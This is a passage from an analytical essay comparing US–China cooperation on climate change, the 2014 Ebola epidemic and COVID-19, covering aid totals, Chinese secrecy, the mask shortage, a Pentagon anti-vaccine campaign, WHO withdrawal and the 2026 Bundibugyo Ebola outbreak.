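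By the UN's count, China gave less than the Netherlands. China's own figure is much higher, at 750 million yuan (about $123 million) offered in four rounds of aid by late November 2014. The UN left out some of the ambulances, pickup trucks, incinerators and protective equipment that China sent, and assigned no monetary value to its doctors and laboratory staff. These omissions affect China's total more than most donors' totals, because China prefers to send goods and people instead of money.

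China had sent more than 600 medical staff by early January 2015, according to its National Health Commission's *How did the Chinese medical team help Africa fight Ebola?* (2015), and the total later doubled. China's mobile laboratory reportedly tested a fifth of all samples in Sierra Leone. The Chinese ambassador to Liberia said that his country had built, run and staffed its treatment unit in Monrovia, and that no other country had done the same.

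Huang goes further and adjusts each country's funding for its income per person, which puts China close to Britain and ahead of every other rich donor except the United States. This adjustment is too generous to China. Dividing aid by income per person is the same as multiplying aid's share of the economy by the population, so it favours countries with large populations, and China's was the largest. The United States spent about 14 times as much as even China's own figure for its spending, from an economy less than twice the size.

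China deserves credit for acting early. It sent Guinea $50,000 in April, and Liu landed there three days after the WHO declared its emergency, while some Western and Japanese aid groups were pulling their staff out. American disease specialists had also been in the region since the spring. When critics complained in September that China was doing too little, ChinaFile overlooked these specialists in asking whether the comparison with the United States was fair, since China had stayed while the United States was "visibly absent" until Obama announced he was sending troops. But China's two aid packages, in April and August, totaled a little over $5.5 million, far too little to stop an epidemic that was about to overwhelm three countries.

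### Why China helped

Fear that Ebola would reach China was part of the reason, but apparently not a large one. Chinese scientists predicted between 6 and 194 imported cases. China had no direct flights to the three countries. He Xiong, a SARS veteran and deputy director of Beijing's disease control centre, said his first reaction on reading about the outbreak was that it was "not particularly terrible", according to *China rushes help to Ebola-hit countries* (2014), from China's National Health Commission. Huang visited China three times that autumn and noticed no panic.

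The Chinese government worried more about embarrassment. China was hosting the Youth Olympics in August and a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in November, and a single case would have dominated the news from either. In August, it kept athletes from the affected countries out of some events. Sierra Leone and Liberia stayed away, and Nigeria's team withdrew after Chinese officials isolated its athletes and stopped them training. So China's precautions at home lost it some of the goodwill its doctors were earning in Africa.

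Smith admits that she can only guess at Beijing's motives. She suggests three: China's experience of SARS, which had taught even its top leaders how viruses spread; its investments and workers in the region; and a chance to gain recognition as a responsible power. There is good evidence for the last two. China accounted for 47 percent of Sierra Leone's trade and 18 percent of Liberia's, and about 20,000 Chinese citizens were living in the affected countries that summer. Nearly half of them soon left, and the ambassador in Liberia had to ask Chinese companies to keep their workers on site.

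China also needed to improve its reputation in Africa. Critics had long accused Chinese companies of caring only about the region's minerals, and some reports suggested that Chinese mines and roads had helped Ebola spread by bringing infected animals closer to people. Huang writes that China openly used medical aid to compete with other countries for influence in Africa. The rivalry therefore gave China another reason to fight the disease, much as it had made a climate announcement more attractive to both presidents that year.

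American pressure may also have prompted China to give more. On 14 October Obama complained that "a number of countries that have capacity" had not yet stepped up, according to The Hill's *Obama*. He named no countries, but Huang says he was frustrated that China lagged behind in funding, and Cooper (2014) listed China with Japan and Russia among powers that had made only minor contributions. On 24 October Xi pledged another $81 million, about two-thirds of everything China had offered by late November, according to KFF's news digest *Britain, Sweden, China Make Donations To Ebola Efforts In West Africa*.

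Huang notes that China quickly increased its aid after being criticized, but attributes this to its ties with Africa and its fear that imported cases would disrupt events it was hosting. One of those events was the upcoming summit in Beijing, where Xi would also have to face Obama and about twenty other leaders. The criticism probably influenced China too, and Rice's visit and Smith's graph may have as well. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much each mattered. Still, the October pledge is the best candidate for a large change that one government made because of what the other wanted, and China's wish to avoid looking stingy explains it at least as well as fear of the virus does.

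There is no sign of a similar change on the American side. Smith says that in September she asked the main agencies whether more civilian aid could outpace the virus, and that they all said no. Obama then sent the troops. Nothing in her account suggests that the decision depended on what China would do.

### The Africa CDC

The two governments kept working together after the worst of the epidemic had passed. In June 2015 their health ministers renewed an agreement on infectious diseases. China was also active in the Global Health Security Agenda, an American-led partnership to help poorer countries detect and stop outbreaks.

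Their most lasting joint project was a disease control agency for the whole continent, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). The idea was African and older than the epidemic. African governments had recognised the need for such an agency at a summit in Abuja in July 2013, according to Infection Control Today, and Ebola made it urgent. John Kerry signed an American memorandum of support on 13 April 2015, as Sifferlin (2015) reported. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments said they planned to work jointly with the African Union on the new agency, a promise recorded in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). China signed its own memorandum with the African Union on 15 June 2016. (Smith dates both memoranda to 2016.)

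American, Chinese and African Union officials met on the day of the Chinese signing. By then China had given the agency $2 million in cash, and the United States had committed $10 million and was equipping its emergency operations centre, according to the African Union (2016). The two countries had also jointly trained the agency's fellows that year. The sums were small, and each country had signed a separate agreement with the African Union. But they were now planning together for the next epidemic, whereas in 2014 they had mostly worked in the same places with their own people and equipment.

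### Little to lose by helping

Neither country seems to have given up any competitive advantage. The United States spent far more than China, which by Grieco's reasoning should have worried it. But the gap hardly mattered, because China could not have turned a saving of $1.7 billion into a threat to the United States.

The Chinese army may have gained a little from the mission. One of its hospitals assembled 31 medical staff and 150 tons of supplies in three days, and Huang notes that this speed demonstrated a new ability to send forces far from home. Washington asked China to send more, though an American official who judged everything by relative gains might have objected to giving a rival's army such practice.

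The two countries mostly worked separately on drugs and vaccines, which were a likelier source of advantage because they could bring profits and prestige. China's military medical academy announced its own Ebola drug in August 2014, and Chinese scientists developed their own vaccine. When supplies of ZMapp, an experimental American treatment, ran out, a small Chinese company used information in ZMapp's patent to make about 100 doses of a similar drug within three months. Patients may well have benefited, but the Americans had shared nothing that wasn't already public.

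On the five-level scale, most of the Ebola response was parallel action. The two countries sent money, soldiers and doctors to the same region for overlapping reasons, and the American response would very probably have looked the same without China. The shared laboratory work, the survivor study and the training for the Africa CDC count as coordinated action, though none of them cost much. If American pressure did produce Xi's October pledge, the pledge was a larger adjustment, but only by China.

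The cooperation also never faced a severe test, though it survived some friction. Rice made her request in Beijing only weeks after the Chinese fighter's close pass by an American patrol plane, and a few months after the hacking charges. Smith advises officials to keep work on disease separate from the wider relationship. This was easy in 2014 because neither government seems to have tried to use the epidemic as leverage in its other disputes.

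## Why did cooperation break down during COVID-19?

The United States had withdrawn most of its disease specialists from China before a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019. Greenberg found in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (2020) that the US CDC employed 47 people in China in March 2019 and 14 that December. Only three of the 14 were Americans. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* gives the same totals but dates the decline only to sometime since January 2017.

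The CDC closed an HIV programme with eleven employees, who would probably have been little help against a new lung disease. The more important loss was in its programme for spotting new infections, which went from four Americans and ten Chinese to no Americans and five Chinese by the end of the year. Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who worked inside the China CDC, trained the Chinese investigators who went to the scene of outbreaks. She left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end in September, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The US National Science Foundation and USAID closed their Beijing offices at about the same time.

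Rivalry was part of the reason. An American official told Reuters that the White House saw the health relationship as one-sided. When the US ambassador, Terry Branstad, defended it, someone in the administration told him to "get with the program". Tom Frieden, who led the US CDC under Obama, described the administration's message as an instruction not to work with a rival.

The CDC also had ordinary budget reasons for cutting its posts in China. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the agency about $600 million to improve the detection of outbreaks around the world, and that money ran out in 2019. The CDC had already decided to concentrate on ten countries, which did not include China. American health officials had argued for years over whether China should pay for its own training programme, and the CDC said the programme no longer needed a resident adviser. Rivalry probably contributed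 less to the shortage of money than to the weak support for keeping the posts in China once money was short.

The two countries had also quarrelled over H7N9, the bird flu that China reported promptly in 2013. In August 2018, *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner 2018) reported that American officials had been asking for samples of a newer strain for over a year, for work on vaccines. The US CDC then told Fortune that it had received most of what it had asked for (Fleishman 2018, *China Has Been Withholding Bird Flu Samples for a Year*). The WHO said the Americans had received five H7N9 viruses since May, and a source at the China CDC dated the shipment to July (Shan and Wang 2018, *China sharing virus samples, WHO says*).

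These accounts are consistent if China sent the viruses after a long delay. Fleishman suggested the trade war might be to blame, but the Americans had been waiting for them since about the summer of 2017, months before the first tariffs. The WHO pointed to increasingly complicated national rules on exporting pathogens. China kept publishing the genetic sequences of its H7N9 viruses, so the exchange had become slower and less reliable but had not stopped.

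### What China kept quiet

By 27 December 2019, a commercial laboratory had assembled most of the genome of a new virus from a patient in Wuhan. Three days later, the city's health authority sent hospitals urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia, and someone leaked them online within minutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, the WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from ProMED, an American website that collects early reports of disease, not from the Chinese government. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a young doctor who had warned his former classmates about the outbreak and who died of the disease in February 2020.

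The American government also heard early, on 3 January, when Gao Fu, the head of the China CDC, told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about the outbreak. But scientists in other countries also needed the genome to make tests, and China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Three government laboratories had decoded the genome by 5 January. The Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) found from internal documents and recordings that the laboratories released their results only after Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, published his own on 11 January. In the meantime, Thai scientists had no Chinese sequence to compare with the virus from a sick traveller from Wuhan.

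Chinese officials were also slow to admit that people were infecting one another. On 14 January the National Health Commission held a confidential teleconference on controlling the disease, and the next day it sent provincial authorities 63 pages of confidential instructions. The China CDC raised its emergency response to the highest level without announcing it, according to a chronology from Oxford University Press (2024). That same day Wuhan's health authority told the public it had no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission. The government confirmed such transmission on 20 January. The Japan Times (2020) cites an early projection that acting one week sooner could have cut cases by 66 percent.

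None of this secrecy seems to have been aimed at the United States, since officials hid the outbreak from Chinese citizens as well. The WHO's representative in Beijing complained privately that China was giving his agency information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. The Associated Press blamed tight control of information and competition among Chinese health institutions, which would both have existed without any quarrel with Washington.

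The Chinese government describes the same weeks very differently. The National Health Commission's *Timeline* (2021) reports 30 briefings to the United States between 3 January and 3 February, along with phone calls between the heads of the two countries' disease control agencies on 4 and 8 January. *Viral Mistruths* (2021), from ICAS, a Washington institute with Chinese backing, criticizes Americans for accepting the story of a cover-up without question.

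The Chinese account is partly right. The Congressional Research Service judged that China shared information faster and more fully than during SARS, when it waited more than two months. Redfield evidently learned of the outbreak within days. But Wuhan reported no new infections during a provincial political meeting from 12 to 17 January, so even daily briefings based on the official figures would have been misleading.

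### Praise, offers and a travel ban

American officials offered on 4, 6 and 27 January to send a team of US CDC experts, but China did not accept. On 14 February the American health secretary, Alex Azar, complained on television that the team still had no permission to enter.

According to the Chinese timeline, China told Washington on 30 January that American experts would be welcome on a joint mission with the WHO. The 25-member mission toured China from 16 to 24 February and included two Americans, Weigong Zhou of the US CDC and Clifford Lane of the National Institutes of Health. China therefore admitted American experts as members of a WHO mission rather than as an American team, and did so several weeks after the first offer. In 2013, by contrast, it had let American epidemiologists help analyse the H7N9 outbreak directly.

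On 31 January Trump barred entry to most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days. The WHO had declared an international emergency the day before and advised against travel restrictions. Hua Chunying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, accused the United States of spreading fear and said it had given China no substantive help (Wang 2020, *China Daily*). On 7 February Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that his department had helped transport nearly 17.8 tons of donated medical supplies to China, and he offered up to $100 million to China and other affected countries (Pompeo 2020, *The United States Announces Assistance to Combat the Novel Coronavirus*).

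Trump was friendly towards China throughout these weeks. On 24 January he thanked Xi on behalf of the American people and praised China's "efforts and transparency" (Michigan Public, 2020). After a call on 7 February he described Xi as "strong, sharp and powerfully focused" (The Washington Times, 2020). The two governments had signed a partial trade deal in mid-January, and Trump had an obvious interest in preserving it. But warm relations between the leaders did not get the American team into China or make Chinese officials more open.

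Some American officials thought the outbreak in China might benefit the United States. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, suggested that it could speed the return of jobs to the country. He could say this because the epidemic still seemed to be China's problem. The US CDC did not tell Americans to prepare for a domestic outbreak until 25 February, more than a month after China had confirmed that the virus spread between people.

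### The quarrel in March

On the day of that warning, Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, accused China of mishandling the epidemic through censorship. The governments were already fighting over journalists. In February Washington had classified five Chinese state media companies as arms of the Chinese government, and Beijing had expelled three reporters from The Wall Street Journal over a headline. In early March Washington limited how many Chinese citizens those companies could employ in the United States. China then expelled American journalists working for The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, which had published some of the best reporting from Wuhan.

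On 12 March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. There was no evidence for this. Trump began saying "Chinese virus" and explained that he was responding to the accusation. *U.S.-China Coordination Missing in Action on Coronavirus* (Feigenbaum, 2020) reports that some Chinese state media also hinted that China could withhold medical goods and leave the United States in a "hell of coronavirus". Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador to the United States, publicly distanced himself from the claim about the army.

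By then China was reporting no new local cases in Wuhan and sending doctors and equipment abroad, while American hospitals were filling up. When a reporter asked Trump on 21 March about his earlier praise for China, he said it "could have been transparent much earlier", KVIA reported.

Trump and Xi spoke again by phone on 27 March. Trump said afterwards that the two countries were working closely together, and for two or three weeks both governments softened their language. Two days after the call, a planeload of masks, gloves and gowns from Shanghai landed in New York.

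The truce coincided with the worst of the American shortage of protective equipment. China made about half of the world's masks before the pandemic and had imported about two billion more in January and February. Wyne (2020) pointed out in *Why China and the U.S. can't cooperate to fight coronavirus* that American tariffs had already reduced imports of Chinese medical goods. The administration now exempted some of these goods. In April Washington restricted mask exports, and new Chinese quality checks delayed shipments.

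A mask worn in Wuhan cannot also protect a nurse in New York, whereas both countries benefit from a stable climate or the end of an epidemic. When protective equipment is scarce, greater fear makes each government more anxious to get it first. A shared danger can therefore give rivals new things to compete over, which simple versions of the argument about common threats leave out.

On 14 April Trump suspended payments to the WHO, which he accused of helping China to hide the epidemic. Two weeks later he said he had seen evidence that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and talked of punishing China with new tariffs. On 29 May he announced that the United States was ending its relationship with the WHO. Recordings obtained by the Associated Press do not support the charge of collusion. WHO officials had praised China in public while complaining privately that it was stalling, probably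 because they could not compel a government to share information and hoped that flattery would work. The United States gave formal notice in July that it would withdraw a year later, but Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office.

### Vaccines and influence

In May 2020 Xi promised that any Chinese vaccine would become a "global public good". The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, put Americans first and let companies charge other countries what they liked for the remaining doses. China used its doses partly to gain influence. In a speech in July, the president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte, asked Xi for early access to a vaccine and vowed to stop challenging China's expansion in the South China Sea. Days later, China's foreign minister announced that the Philippines would have priority.

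American commanders were alarmed, and Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how they responded. From the spring of 2020 until mid-2021, soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran fake social media accounts that disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts aimed at the Philippines, most of which posed as Filipinos. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the soldiers and contractors used the accounts to tell Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, which made the main vaccine available in the Philippines, said its product contained nothing from pigs.

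During the pandemic, the US military ran an online campaign against China. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." At least six senior American diplomats objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. A secret 2019 order allowed the Pentagon to ignore them by giving competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the military that its accounts were easy to identify and were spreading false information. The campaign continued into Biden's presidency, until the White House banned it in the spring of 2021.

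Nobody knows how many people the campaign deterred from getting vaccinated. Only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated in June 2021, when Duterte threatened to jail people who refused. But doses were still scarce, many people already distrusted China, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had damaged confidence in vaccines a few years earlier.

The campaign is stronger evidence about the American military's motives than about its effect on the Philippines. Sinovac's vaccine was less effective than the best American ones, but the WHO approved it, and for about a year it was the main one Filipinos could get. The campaign falls below the bottom of the five-level scale because American officers tried to discredit China's help against a danger to both China and the United States.

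China was running its own propaganda campaign. Its officials suggested that the virus might have come from Fort Detrick, an American army research centre, and Chinese intelligence officers used fake accounts to spread the story, according to a US Justice Department complaint. The Pentagon presented its work partly as a response to China's campaign. That campaign may explain the Pentagon's early posts blaming China for the virus, but it hardly explains the warnings about pork.

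### Where did the virus come from?

China froze serious research into the virus's origin in the first weeks of the outbreak, as the Associated Press' *Toxic* reported in 2024 on the basis of unpublished emails and documents. Officials closed laboratories, and some Chinese researchers could not leave the country. *Toxic* attributed the freeze to infighting among Chinese scientists and politicians as well as the quarrel with foreigners. The freeze began months before Trump's accusations, so it was not simply a response to them.

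A joint team from China and the WHO reported in March 2021 that the virus had probably reached people from bats through another animal, and that a laboratory accident was extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that his experts had struggled to get raw data and that every hypothesis remained open. In July, six months after Trump left office, China rejected Tedros's plan for a second phase of the investigation, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

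The WHO asked a new group of independent scientists to investigate where the virus came from. They reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. But they could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the material they had asked for, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

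By then the two governments had published conflicting accounts of the pandemic. In April 2025, when each country's tariffs on the other were above 100 percent, the White House published a web page declaring that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. Twelve days later the Chinese government (2025) issued a white paper defending its own record and promising to expose America's "mismanaged pandemic response". China's National Health Commission (2025) argued that the next phase of the search for the virus's origin should take place mainly in the United States. It cited a US CDC study that found antibodies to the virus in 106 of 7,389 blood samples taken in nine states between 13 December 2019 and 17 January 2020.

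That study gives little support to an American origin. Antibodies to ordinary colds can produce some false positives. Even if every result was correct, the study would show only that the virus reached the United States earlier than anyone noticed, which could easily have happened if it was already spreading undetected in Wuhan that autumn. Most scientists who have studied the early cases still favour an animal source in or near Wuhan. But their case would be stronger with the Chinese data, which China has chosen to withhold even though this leaves it under suspicion.

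### The WHO without the United States

Trump ordered second withdrawals from both the WHO and the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. The WHO withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. In the WHO order, he blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19 and complained that China paid far less than the United States despite its much larger population. This was again an objection about relative gains. But if the aim was to stop China from benefiting at American expense, leaving was poorly suited to it, because China now faces less competition for influence in the WHO. In May 2025 China promised the organisation an extra $500 million over five years.

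According to the WHO, its other members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent a repeat of 2020, on 20 May 2025. American negotiators had left the talks in January, so the United States will have no duties under it.

Countries cannot sign the treaty until they agree on an annex about sharing samples. The annex would require governments to share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, and in return would give countries access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. The 2018 dispute over H7N9 was about the first part of this exchange, sharing pathogens, because China had the virus and the United States wanted it for vaccine research.

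In May 2026 the members gave themselves another year to finish the annex. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains what divides them. African governments want countries to keep control of the pathogens they supply, and want users to accept binding obligations early. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, and fears that strict contracts would slow research. China belongs to a group of 33 mostly developing countries that pushes for fairer sharing, but it also has large vaccine companies that would have to honour the contracts.

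A French diplomat, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in autumn 2026, as Cullinan reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026). On 13 November, WHO members again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The main dispute is between countries that expect to supply samples and countries that expect to make vaccines from them. Better US–China relations would not settle it, though an agreement without the United States would leave out many of the companies whose vaccines other countries want.

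### The scientists who kept working together

While their governments traded accusations, American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together. *Consolidation in a Crisis* (2020), by Caroline Fry and colleagues, compared coronavirus research from before the pandemic with papers from its first months. Joint work by authors in the two countries rose from 3.6 percent of the world's coronavirus papers to 4.9 percent, even though research teams in general became smaller and included fewer countries. *Scientific Globalism during a Global Crisis* (2021), by Jenny Lee and John Haupt, found that despite the political tension, countries published a larger share of their COVID-19 research with foreign partners than of their other research, and made more of it free to read.

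Fry and her colleagues suggest that scientists in a hurry relied on leading partners. Many of the Americans and Chinese would already have known one another, and the years of training and exchange before 2017 may have continued to help after the official programmes had shrunk. They also had very little to lose by working together, since co-authors both get credit for a paper and neither has to give up anything to a competitor.

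The papers weaken the idea that hostility between the two countries had made joint work impossible. But scientists needed their governments to admit a foreign team to Wuhan, open a laboratory's records or decide who got the first vaccines. The Chinese government also restricted what its scientists could publish about the virus, especially about its origin, so co-authorship was easiest on questions that neither government objected to.

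### Secrecy, politics, lost contacts or rivalry

Bao-Ping Zhu, who held Linda Quick's post as resident adviser from 2007 to 2011, told Reuters that governments could have moved much faster if the post had still been filled. A resident adviser hears rumours from colleagues that never reach an official briefing. Scott McNabb, who spent 20 years at the US CDC, doubted that having an adviser there would have made a big difference, because Chinese officials were silencing their own doctors.

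McNabb's view fits the events better. Redfield could already telephone Gao, whose agency lacked the authority to warn the public. A few days' extra notice would have helped only if Washington had used it, and Washington made poor use of the five weeks after 20 January. The lost contacts may have mattered more later, when the governments needed people who trusted one another to arrange visits and exchange samples.

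Chinese secrecy did harm and gave Americans a legitimate grievance. It best explains why the virus's origin has not been settled, because China alone holds much of the evidence. But it does not explain the wider breakdown in cooperation very well. China had been more secretive about SARS, and a decade of close cooperation followed. Trump praised China's transparency during the weeks when its concealment was most damaging. He turned against China in March, when it was publishing more.

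Trump's change of tone fits his political needs, but those needs don't fully explain the breakdown. He praised Xi when the trade deal was new and the United States had few known cases, and blamed China once Americans were dying in an election year. By late March his campaign was accusing Democrats of "siding with the Chinese". Yet China had refused an American team while Trump was still being friendly, and Chinese officials had their own reason to blame foreigners because people at home were angry over Li Wenliang's death. Biden kept the United States in the WHO, but his election did not bring back the old partnership.

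Wyne argued in March 2020 that the two countries had become so distrustful that even a global health crisis made their relations worse. The campaign against Chinese vaccines is the best evidence for this, since the US military planned it as part of a contest for influence and two administrations allowed it. The H7N9 delay and the staff cuts also show that relations were deteriorating before the new virus was known. But people in both governments resisted. American diplomats opposed the propaganda, Branstad defended the health programmes, and Cui disowned a conspiracy theory that his ministry had spread. Their resistance suggests that rivalry did not make the breakdown inevitable. Rivalry also does not easily explain why the United States ceded influence in the WHO to China.

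Feigenbaum, a former American diplomat, blamed several of these causes, including both leaders' characters and both bureaucracies' habit of treating every problem as part of their security competition. That seems right, and the causes also made one another worse. China's secrecy gave American politicians something to attack, the rivalry made the attack popular, and each attack gave Chinese officials another reason to keep their records closed.

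The breakdown in cooperation was harder to stop because the virus reached China before the United States. In January and February, China was desperate, while most American leaders thought the danger was small or far away. By late March the Americans were desperate, and China had contained its outbreak and wanted credit for it. The two governments were never equally frightened at the same time, and each could compare its performance with the other's as the death tolls came in. Xi and Trump came closest to a common effort in the weeks after their call on 27 March, when China had masks to sell and the United States badly needed them.

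## What explains the difference between the cases?

The table compares the four main episodes. Climate has two rows because the US and China made a joint announcement in 2014 but stopped their climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

| Case | Severity and nearness of the threat | Could one side blame the other? | Did helping cost a competitive advantage? | Domestic motives | Working-level ties | Issue linkage | Leaders | Level reached |
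|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate 2014 | Severe but slow for both | Yes, and each did | Hardly | China: smog, economic reform. US: power station rules, Obama's legacy | Strong | Little | Both wanted a success | Parallel action, some coordinated |
| Climate 2022 | Much the same | Yes, as before | Not in the talks, though clean technology had become a contest | Both had their own clean energy programmes | Strong between the envoys | China suspended talks over Taiwan | Biden wanted the talks, Xi was willing to stop them | Talk, then none for about 100 days |
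| Ebola 2014 | Deadly but far from both | Hardly | No | China: reputation, trade and workers in Africa. US: ending the epidemic before it spread | Strong | Little | Obama asked, Xi agreed | Parallel action, some coordinated |
| COVID-19 | Severe and immediate, but China faced it first | Yes, China for its secrecy | Yes for masks and vaccines, less for information | Both governments had failures to explain at home | Much reduced | Some, over medical goods | Friendly until March 2020, then hostile | Talk at best, and later sabotage |

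### The most frightening case

Fear does not explain the difference, because the two governments cooperated less on COVID-19 than on Ebola or climate change, which were less immediate threats to them. COVID-19 shut down cities in both countries within a few months and eventually killed more than a million Americans. Ebola killed two people in the United States in 2014, and climate change was not going to cause a comparable medical emergency before Obama left office. American and Chinese specialists shared a laboratory in Sierra Leone during the Ebola outbreak, but during COVID-19 the American military tried to scare people away from Chinese vaccines.

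Ebola did not frighten Washington much at first. *Health Diplomacy Lessons from the Last Ebola Outbreak*, by Kralev, records the recollections of Jimmy Kolker, who ran the US health department's foreign relations in 2014. Kolker says the White House began by asking "What are the U.S. interests?" and "Is this our problem?", and that the immediate risk to Americans was "almost nonexistent". Officials changed their minds when experts projected that cases would exceed any ability to treat them and that the virus would eventually cross the Atlantic. So fear did matter, but officials feared what experts had forecast, and the government still had time to act.

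The simple claim can still account for COVID-19 if both sides must be afraid at once, since in 2020 they were afraid at different times. It does not account for climate. China suspended climate talks in 2022, even though the danger was at least as serious for both countries as in 2014, scientists were if anything surer of it, and Xie Zhenhua and John Kerry were still dealing with each other. Fear of climate change can hardly have fallen between those two years, so something else must account for the difference.

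A nearby danger may even make cooperation harder. Both rivals can send what they have to spare when people are dying in a third country, but when the deaths are at home, each government needs its own supplies and voters want to know who is to blame. Ebola and COVID-19 fit this idea. The suspension of climate talks in August 2022 does not, because the danger was no nearer then than in July.

### Blame and the price of helping

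Blame is a clear difference between the Ebola and COVID-19 cases. Few people held Washington or Beijing responsible for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2020, Americans had good reason to complain about Chinese secrecy over COVID-19, and Chinese officials responded with the unsupported claim that the virus came from a US Army laboratory.

Blame alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. The two countries had blamed each other over climate for twenty years, with some justice on both sides, and still agreed on wording in 2014. They also worked together for a decade after SARS, even though China's cover-up of SARS was worse than its cover-up of COVID-19. This may be because SARS killed nobody in the United States. If blame harms cooperation mainly when a government has many deaths to explain, then a more severe threat makes blame more damaging, contrary to the simple claim that it brings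 rivals together.

The explanation that fits the most cases in the table is how much each government had to give up to help. In 2014 both governments announced climate targets close to what they already planned, and the Ebola response took money and staff but gave neither country an edge over the other. Masks and vaccines were harder to share because they were scarce at home and won influence abroad. Neither government knowingly gave up a competitive advantage in any of the four cases, so none reached the top of the five-level scale.

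Even so, the two countries did not always cooperate when doing so required little sacrifice. Chinese officials stopped laboratories from publishing the virus's genome, which the laboratories had already decoded, though China would have lost no advantage over the United States by releasing it. The climate talks that China suspended in 2022 required almost nothing of it. The explanation is also somewhat circular, because negotiators choose what to put in an agreement. Podesta, Stern and Xie left painful commitments out of the 2014 announcement, so it is unsurprising that it required little sacrifice.

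### Politics at home, contacts and leaders

Domestic motives explain well what each government promised and what it then did about those promises. Smog and economic reform motivated China's targets, and the United States left the Paris Agreement twice because of party politics. Domestic motives explain less well whether the two governments acted together. In August 2022 both had strong reasons at home to cut emissions and kept doing so, but their envoys were not speaking. Another problem with this explanation is that every government has domestic motives for everything it does, so a historian can always find one afterwards.

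Working relationships look important in the health cases, since they were strong in 2014 and much weaker by the end of 2019. CSIS's 2025 brief *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* finds that in every major issue the two countries had negotiated effectively over 45 years, the negotiators had both the authority to decide and a personal relationship. Kerry and Xie had both in the summer of 2022, but that did not save their talks. Robert Redfield's telephone calls with Gao Fu in January 2020 did not make China transparent either. Such ties probably help governments carry out what they have already decided to do. They also partly result from goodwill between governments, as the staff cuts before 2020 suggest.

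Issue linkage explains the 2022 suspension but very little else in the table. China also had a grievance in 2014, when the US charged five Chinese officers with hacking, but it did not use climate as leverage then. Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than those charges did, and by 2022 there was much less of a good relationship left to protect. Either or both of these differences could plausibly explain why China acted differently in 2022, but the two climate cases alone are not enough to tell.

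Friendliness between presidents seems to matter less than whether they want a particular joint project enough to order their officials to do it. Obama asked Xi for help on both climate and Ebola, and Xi agreed. Biden and Xi restarted the climate talks when they met in Bali. But Trump and Xi were on excellent terms in the first weeks of COVID-19, and an American team still could not get into Wuhan.

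### Two successes from one autumn

Four cases are too few to choose among this many explanations, and the two successes are so closely linked that they almost count as one. Both came in the autumn of 2014. Susan Rice asked China for more help against Ebola during a trip to prepare for the summit where the two presidents would announce their climate targets, and both presidents wanted good news from that summit.

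Ebola and COVID-19 differ on almost every factor. COVID-19 was nearer and deadlier to both countries, gave Americans someone to blame, and made medical goods scarce. It also arrived when the two countries had few contacts and bad relations. Comparing the two outbreaks could therefore support any of these explanations. The two climate cases make a better comparison because the danger was much the same and China had the same negotiator. But a trade war and two changes of American president came between them.

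What would help is a case in which some of these conditions changed and others did not.

### Ebola again, in 2018 and 2026

Ebola returned to the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018, just after the trade war began, and killed 2,287 people over 22 months. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* records that the United States was again the largest donor, giving $252 million of the $734 million contributed by the end of 2019. But the United States kept its staff away from the front lines because of fighting in the area. The White House had disbanded its global health security team in May 2018, so nobody there was running the response as Gayle Smith had in 2014.

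Smith writes that US–China cooperation had already declined by this time, though she gives no details. The decline fits the worsening relationship, but the two governments also had less to do together. Responders now had a vaccine, which they gave to more than 236,000 people, and the WHO and the Congolese government led the work. Washington did not need to ask one embassy after another for mobile laboratories.

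The 2026 outbreak is a more useful comparison because the need was at least as great as in 2014. Laboratories confirmed it in the DRC on 15 May. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rarer kind of Ebola for which doctors had no vaccine or specific treatment. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. According to Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026), the Africa CDC called it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, with one and a half times as many cases as the West African epidemic had at the same stage.

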